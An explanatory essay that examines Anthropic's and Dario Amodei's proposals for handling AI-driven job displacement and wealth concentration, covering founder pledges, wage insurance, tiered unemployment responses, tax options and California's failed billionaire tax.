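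The pledge's value would probably rise with the need for it. If AI replaced a lot of labor, Anthropic's shares would probably be worth much more, and if AI disappointed, the shares would fall but fewer people would need help. A tenfold rise in the share price would make the pledge worth $1.1 trillion, but that would still cover only about two months of the shift in the extreme scenario, and charities would have to sell more shares than Anthropic and its investors sold in the record offering of November 2026.

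Giving by all the owners of AI companies would matter much more. If the industry reached the $30 trillion that Amodei imagines, 80% of it would be $24 trillion, or more than three and a half years of the $6.6 trillion annual shift. But most shares in Anthropic, and most in its competitors, belong to investors who have pledged nothing. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that wealth from the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, which is about half of 1% of the annual shift.

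The money may not go to displaced workers. The pledge doesn't require it to, and donors who want to do the most good per dollar have a strong reason to prefer malaria nets in Africa to income support in Ohio, because the same money saves more lives. Pollard reports that charities working on global health and animal welfare are already preparing for donations from Anthropic's staff. Of the four promises, only the Public Benefit Fund comes with a stated interest in workers.

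Philanthropy is weakest as an answer to concentrated power, because it doesn't restore the leverage people get from their work. People who live on a donor's gifts have no vote on whether the gifts continue, whereas Alaskans could at least vote to defend their dividend.

Philanthropy can still help start projects that the public then takes over. Carnegie gave libraries only to towns that supplied the land and promised to spend a tenth of the building's cost on upkeep every year, normally from taxes. The founders could likewise fund trials of different kinds of support for displaced workers, sooner than most governments would. If one kind of support worked, extending it to millions of people would require tax revenue.

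## Proposals for companies and governments

"The Adolescence of Technology" proposes five remedies for job loss: better data, a choice by AI companies about how they sell, help for employees, giving by the rich, and taxes. Amodei thinks private measures are useful but that a problem this large "will require government intervention."

### Data on displacement

Amodei first asks for accurate figures on job displacement as it happens. He points out that official statistics lack detailed, frequent data on which firms and industries use AI, and the Anthropic Economic Index covers only Claude's users. In his June essay, he adds that governments have records AI companies don't. State unemployment insurance files, for instance, list the employer and pay of almost every employee. If officials also knew when each employer adopted AI, they could check whether adopters hire fewer young people than similar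 firms that haven't adopted it.

Congress would have to pay for much of this, and employers would have to report things they might prefer to keep quiet. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers on its mass layoff form whether automation contributed. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that no company had yet said yes. This is unsurprising, because an employer that says yes gains nothing and risks bad publicity.

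Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework on 10 June, alongside Amodei's essay. The company proposes reporting requirements for employers and AI developers, including itself, and a small government unit to track AI's spread through the economy and warn when conditions call for a response. It also wants surveys to ask how much workers use AI. This is a better question than New York's because a manager can answer it without explaining why the company cut staff.

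### Steering customers

Amodei distinguishes companies that use AI for "cost savings," doing the same work with fewer people, from those that use it for "innovation," doing more with the same people. He accepts that the market will produce both and that a competitive AI company has to serve both, but thinks such a company has some room to steer customers toward innovation.

Suppose ten analysts cost a firm $100,000 each, and an AI system that costs $10,000 per analyst doubles each analyst's output. The firm could keep five analysts and produce what it already sells for $550,000, or keep all ten and produce twice as much for $1.1 million. Keeping everyone is more profitable only if customers pay more than $550,000 for the extra work. Many firms will keep only five because the savings are more certain than the extra sales.

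The AI company, by contrast, earns $50,000 if the firm cuts staff and $100,000 if the firm keeps them, so it has a commercial reason to encourage the choice Amodei prefers. That reason disappears once AI can do the analysts' whole job, because the AI company can then charge for replacing them.

Amodei wrote in January that Anthropic was "actively thinking about this." By June, Anthropic said it was training business customers and giving them tools to measure how well their staff use AI. It advised employers to decide in advance how to use the time AI frees up, and to redesign early-career jobs around AI. But it set no target for how many customers should keep their staff, so outsiders can't judge whether these efforts work. It also acknowledged that a firm that slows down alone loses business to those that don't.

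### Reassigning employees or continuing to pay them

In the short term, Amodei wants employers to find new roles for employees instead of laying them off. In the long term, he thinks companies that AI has made rich might keep paying employees whose work no longer has market value. He said Anthropic was considering options for its own staff and would share them "in the near future."

The closest public equivalent appears to be a study the company released in October. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that in August, the AI agents that employees direct worked six hours for every hour employees worked. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news article on the study, junior staff fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. In an April survey, about a third of managers in machine learning said they had hired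 fewer people because of AI.

华尔街见闻 also reports that Anthropic has begun building an early-warning system and a way to move staff between roles. These measures match the short-term part of Amodei's promise, but they don't show whether Anthropic would keep paying employees whose work no longer earned it anything.

Reassigning people is also unusually easy at Anthropic because the company tripled in size in a year. Junior employees fell from 21% to 14% of its technical staff, but if that staff also tripled, the number of juniors doubled. An insurer with flat sales has far fewer jobs to move people into.

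Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), a blog post based on a Guardian article, says outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's study shortly before the company's expected stock market listing. The study also recommends that technology employers give workers shares. This proposal comes closer to Amodei's long-term idea because shares could provide an income after wages fell. However, workers would lose both their jobs and their savings if the employer failed.

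An employer that pays people it doesn't need has higher costs than a competitor that never hired them. Amodei expects very small start-ups to replace many large companies, and a company that goes out of business can't support its former staff. His forecast is also mainly about entry-level jobs, and graduates whom nobody hires have no employer to support them. Help for those people would have to come from governments.

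### Anthropic's three levels of response

Anthropic ties its proposals for the US government to the unemployment rate, which was 4.3% when it published them.

| Unemployment | Main proposals | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone; wage insurance; tax credits for retaining and retraining staff; training grants; easier job licensing | Public funds; shares in AI companies for the accounts |
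| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits; help for badly hit industries; payments to people whose benefits have run out; rules to slow displacement | Mostly existing programs, with no new tax named |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; possibly basic income, a sovereign wealth fund and shared equity; more public jobs in fields like care and teaching | New taxes, possibly on capital gains, consumption or AI use |

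When people lose a job and take one that pays less, wage insurance covers part of the difference. An earlier American program for workers over 50 who lost jobs to foreign trade covered half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year. Anthropic cites American research suggesting that wage insurance gets enough people back to work to pay for itself, but notes that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance does not help people who have never had a job.

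The investment accounts would build on the federal accounts for children, which can hold only index funds. Anthropic would extend the accounts first to young adults and workers exposed to AI, and let the accounts hold shares in AI companies. This would spread ownership, but slowly. At 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,400 in five years and $3,400 in 18. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts can't make up for near-term job losses.

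At 10% unemployment, Anthropic would support rules and incentives to control how fast firms displace workers, provided these measures applied to every firm. This is the proposal most likely to reduce Anthropic's sales. Most of the other help at that level of unemployment is temporary, such as unemployment benefits that automatically last longer when the job market worsens.

The ideas for the highest level are the least developed. Anthropic lists a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund and equity-sharing as candidates, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this scenario. A basic income would pay everyone regularly, whether or not they work. A sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a government, would hold stakes in the companies that profit from AI. Equity-sharing would give workers part of those companies directly.

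A basic income of $1,000 a month for 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, which is a tenth of GDP today, or 7% of the larger economy in the extreme scenario of Anthropic's simulations. A public fund would pay much less. If the government owned 10% of the $30 trillion AI industry that Amodei imagines and paid out 4% of the fund each year, each adult would receive about $440 a year. The government would also have to buy the shares, tax companies to get them or persuade the owners to give them up. Owning the shares would then give it a financial reason to regulate AI companies lightly.

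Anthropic's simulations also show a problem with using unemployment as the main trigger. In the extreme scenario, labor's share of income falls steeply, but unemployment reaches only 11.9%. That is below the American peaks of about 25% in the Depression and 14.8% in April 2020, so it would trigger only the middle level of response. If office workers' pay fell immediately instead of gradually, unemployment would be only 3.1%, too low for even the first level. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages, labor's share and the number of people who have stopped looking for work, but it should have set thresholds for these too.

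The framework drew some skepticism. Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* describes Anthropic in its headline as having "a concept of a plan" and questions how the Trump administration would respond. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reported few details about how Anthropic would spend its research money. Its title overstates Anthropic's position, because Anthropic says it is willing to pay its "fair share" but hasn't named a rate or committed to a particular tax.

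Others were discussing shared ownership in the same week. Huamani reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public wealth fund that would hold stock in AI companies. President Trump said he would soon meet AI executives about "giving back something to the public." Neither Altman nor Trump described a finished plan.

### The research fund

Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets out five priorities for $200 million in research funding: how workplaces adopt AI, how people retrain and change jobs, income support, ownership stakes for workers, and public investment. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund could support roughly 7 to 40 projects. One suggestion is a "fire drill" in which a state rapidly expands a promising training program to learn whether it still works on a large scale.

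The agenda also includes long trials of an unconditional income that people could live on, which are expensive to run well. In the largest American trial so far, OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. The payments alone cost $36 million, more than Anthropic's usual maximum grant. Recipients worked a little over an hour less per week than a comparison group. That small effect on work is reassuring, but recipients lived in an economy with plenty of jobs and knew the money would stop, so the trial can't show how people would live if most had no prospect of work.

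Research is a sensible use of Anthropic's money because companies and governments both tend to underfund it. It is also cheap compared with the policies, since the fund would cover only about half an hour of a national basic income of $1,000 a month.

### The shrinking tax base

Both Anthropic's framework and Amodei's essays assume that governments could tax the gains from AI, but the American tax system relies heavily on wages. Anthropic takes this point from *Preserving Fiscal Stability in the Age of Transformative AI* (2025), by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. The United States taxes labor more heavily than capital, so when income moves from workers to owners, the government collects a smaller share of the economy just as more people need support.

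The table applies round tax rates, 30% on labor income and 15% on capital income, to Anthropic's simulations. In the "weaker AI" row, AI displaces people without raising productivity much.

| Case | Output | Labor income | Capital income | Tax revenue | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 60 | 40 | 24.0 | 24.0% |
| Substantial scenario | 108.3 | 60.8 | 47.5 | 25.4 | 23.4% |
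| Extreme scenario | 132.4 | 59.8 | 72.6 | 28.8 | 21.8% |
| Weaker AI | 107.2 | 55.7 | 51.5 | 24.4 | 22.8% |

At these rates, total revenue rises in every case because the economy grows. In the extreme scenario the government has 20% more to spend, which gives some support to Amodei's view that fast growth "should create the tax base for shared prosperity." The weaker AI is a bigger fiscal problem, because revenue grows only 2% while workers lose about 7% of their income. Payroll taxes also pay for most of Social Security and for unemployment insurance, so some programs that displaced workers would need depend directly on other people's wages.

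In the extreme scenario, raising the tax rate on capital from 15% to about 19% would bring revenue back to 24% of output. A rate of about 35% would also pay for the transfer needed to restore office workers' income, about 9% of GDP. These figures assume that investors would build as much as before, which is unlikely at 35%.

### Four kinds of tax

The most direct response is to tax capital income, meaning profits, dividends and gains on shares. In June, Amodei suggested raising the capital gains tax, which he would owe on any shares he sold, though not on those he gave away. The usual objection is that such taxes discourage investment, and the extreme scenario needs an enormous amount of it. This objection is weaker for a company whose high profits come from a lack of competitors, because it would still make most of the same investments if the government taxed away part of the excess profit.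 A more practical difficulty is that owners owe capital gains tax only when they sell. A founder can hold shares for life and borrow against them, and the heirs owe no income tax on the gains made before the founder's death.

A wealth tax avoids this difficulty by taxing what people own, whether or not they sell it. But officials have to value private companies every year, and founders may have to sell shares to pay. The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* notes that nine European countries have repealed wealth taxes, partly because they were costly to administer. Some of those taxes began at fortunes far below a billion dollars and exempted many assets, so they are an imperfect guide to a tax on a few hundred people.

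Consumption taxes, such as the value-added taxes common in Europe, don't depend on how income is divided between workers and owners. They discourage investment less, because people pay them only when they spend. But poorer people spend nearly everything they earn, while billionaires spend a tiny fraction of their wealth. A consumption tax could fund a basic income, and the poor would still gain on balance if everyone received the same payment, but it would barely reduce the largest fortunes.

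A tax on AI use could apply to revenue, computing power or tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process). The 3% tax on revenue that Amodei suggested in 2025 would raise $90 billion a year, or about $330 per American adult, if the industry had annual revenue of $3 trillion and the United States could tax all of it. Even a 100% tax on that revenue wouldn't pay for a basic income of $1,000 a month. In Amodei's example, most of the savings from replacing workers go to employers and their customers, and a general tax would reach those gains too.

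A 3% tax also wouldn't save many jobs. If AI costs $6 for work that a person does for $30, the tax raises its price to $6.18. A rate high enough to protect jobs would also make AI that helps workers much more expensive, since the tax applies equally whether AI assists a nurse or replaces a clerk. Companies could avoid a tax on AI sales by running freely downloadable models on their own computers. Anthropic acknowledges that there isn't yet good evidence on who would end up paying such taxes. It could be AI companies' shareholders, their customers or those customers' employees.

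The best combination of policies probably depends on the goal. Taxes on capital income and consumption can raise the most money, but only a wealth tax or a change in ownership directly reduces large fortunes held in unsold assets. Amodei wants to address both lost jobs and concentrated wealth, so he needs more than the taxes he has named.

### California's billionaire tax

Amodei complains in the January essay that the public backlash against AI favors solutions, such as data center bans and "poorly designed wealth taxes," that wouldn't address the real concerns. He doesn't name a particular tax. The most prominent proposal at the time was in California, where a health workers' union had filed a ballot measure in October 2025 to tax the state's billionaires.

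The measure became Proposition 40. It would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for healthcare, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). The union expected it to raise $100 billion. If Anthropic's seven founders had all been liable and the state had valued their shares at the November listing price, they would have owed about $7 billion, a sixteenth of what they have pledged to give away. Amodei therefore has a personal interest in how wealth taxes are designed, whatever the merits of his criticism.

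The measure did have some design problems. The California Budget & Policy Center warned that the state could lose future income taxes if billionaires left. The measure tried to prevent such departures by covering those who lived in the state at the start of 2026, ten months before the vote, but the center expected lawsuits over that date. People could pay over five years, though the Hoover Institution calculates that this would have added 15% to the bill. A one-time tax also does little to reduce wealth concentration, since a fortune growing 10% a year would recover from a 5% tax in about six months.

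Amodei's criticism is therefore fair if his concern is displacement, because Proposition 40 offered nothing specifically for displaced workers. It is less fair if he means that such taxes miss the real problem altogether. He worries about individuals who own appreciable fractions of GDP, and a tax on billionaires' wealth addresses that more directly than anything else he proposes. He also doesn't explain what would make a wealth tax well designed. People at least couldn't avoid a federal one by moving to another state, since the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. CalMatters' *Newsom's populist act* (2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the California tax but embraced a federal one. However, the Supreme Court has never settled whether the Constitution allows a federal wealth tax.

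Voters rejected Proposition 40, California's wealth tax, by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*. Billionaires spent the $378 million to defeat the tax, more than ten times what supporters spent and less than 0.4% of what the tax was supposed to raise. Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets and which only another ballot measure can undo. Billionaires provided $159 million for it, according to Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*. Opposition from Newsom, Planned Parenthood's California organization and the state's largest teachers' union also contributed to the wealth tax's defeat.

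The outcome is awkward for Amodei's practical argument to billionaires that if they don't support a good tax, they will "inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob." In California they spent heavily against what he might call the bad version and got no tax at all, which served them better in 2026 than his advice would have. The ban they paid for also rules out a better-designed tax, as Yu and colleagues point out. In June the union had offered to cut the rate from 5% to 2%, but Newsom's office still considered the proposal fundamentally flawed. Amodei could yet prove right, since 47% of voters supported the tax and Hwang reports that the union plans to try again in 2028.

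Voters were more willing to tax high incomes. ABC News reports that Washington State kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted a rate of 8.4% above the same level. California itself extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000. Opponents spent much less against these taxes, which can pay for schools and healthcare. But the taxes don't reach a founder whose shares gain $10 billion in a year if the founder sells none of them. Most of the fortunes that worry Amodei have grown this way.

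### Buying time

Amodei describes all these measures as "ways to buy time," because "in the end AI will be able to do everything." A five-year delay would help, because about four million Americans turn 65 each year, so some 20 million people would reach retirement age before the worst of the disruption. Governments could use the same years to modernize unemployment insurance, which many states still run on old computer systems that could not handle the number of claims during the pandemic.

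But "buying time" describes some of the measures better than others. Retraining and tax credits for keeping staff can only delay displacement if AI eventually does everything. A basic income or a public stake in AI companies could last as long as people supported it, so Amodei undersells the taxes that would pay for them. Anthropic warns that tying income more closely to employment, as some delaying measures do, could make matters worse if most people can no longer find work, and it expects to phase out some of its own proposals in that case.

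A delay is also useful only if someone makes the harder decisions in the meantime. Anthropic is waiting for more research before it chooses policies for the highest level of disruption. A three-year income trial that began in early 2027 would end in 2030, when the five years in Amodei's 2025 forecast run out. If powerful AI arrives as soon as he expects, governments will have to choose policies before much of the evidence is available.

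Amodei hopes that AI will eventually help people redesign markets so that everyone benefits, and Anthropic expresses a similar hope in its June framework. This is partly plausible, because AI could help tax officials value private companies, find hidden income and predict how a new tax would affect different families. That would answer several practical objections to taxing wealth.

People would still disagree over who should pay. Californians had a clear choice over whether to tax billionaires, and the two sides wanted different things. Billionaires could also use AI to avoid taxes and to campaign against them. If governments relied on AI systems for advice about redistributing AI companies' wealth, the advice would come from products those companies had trained.
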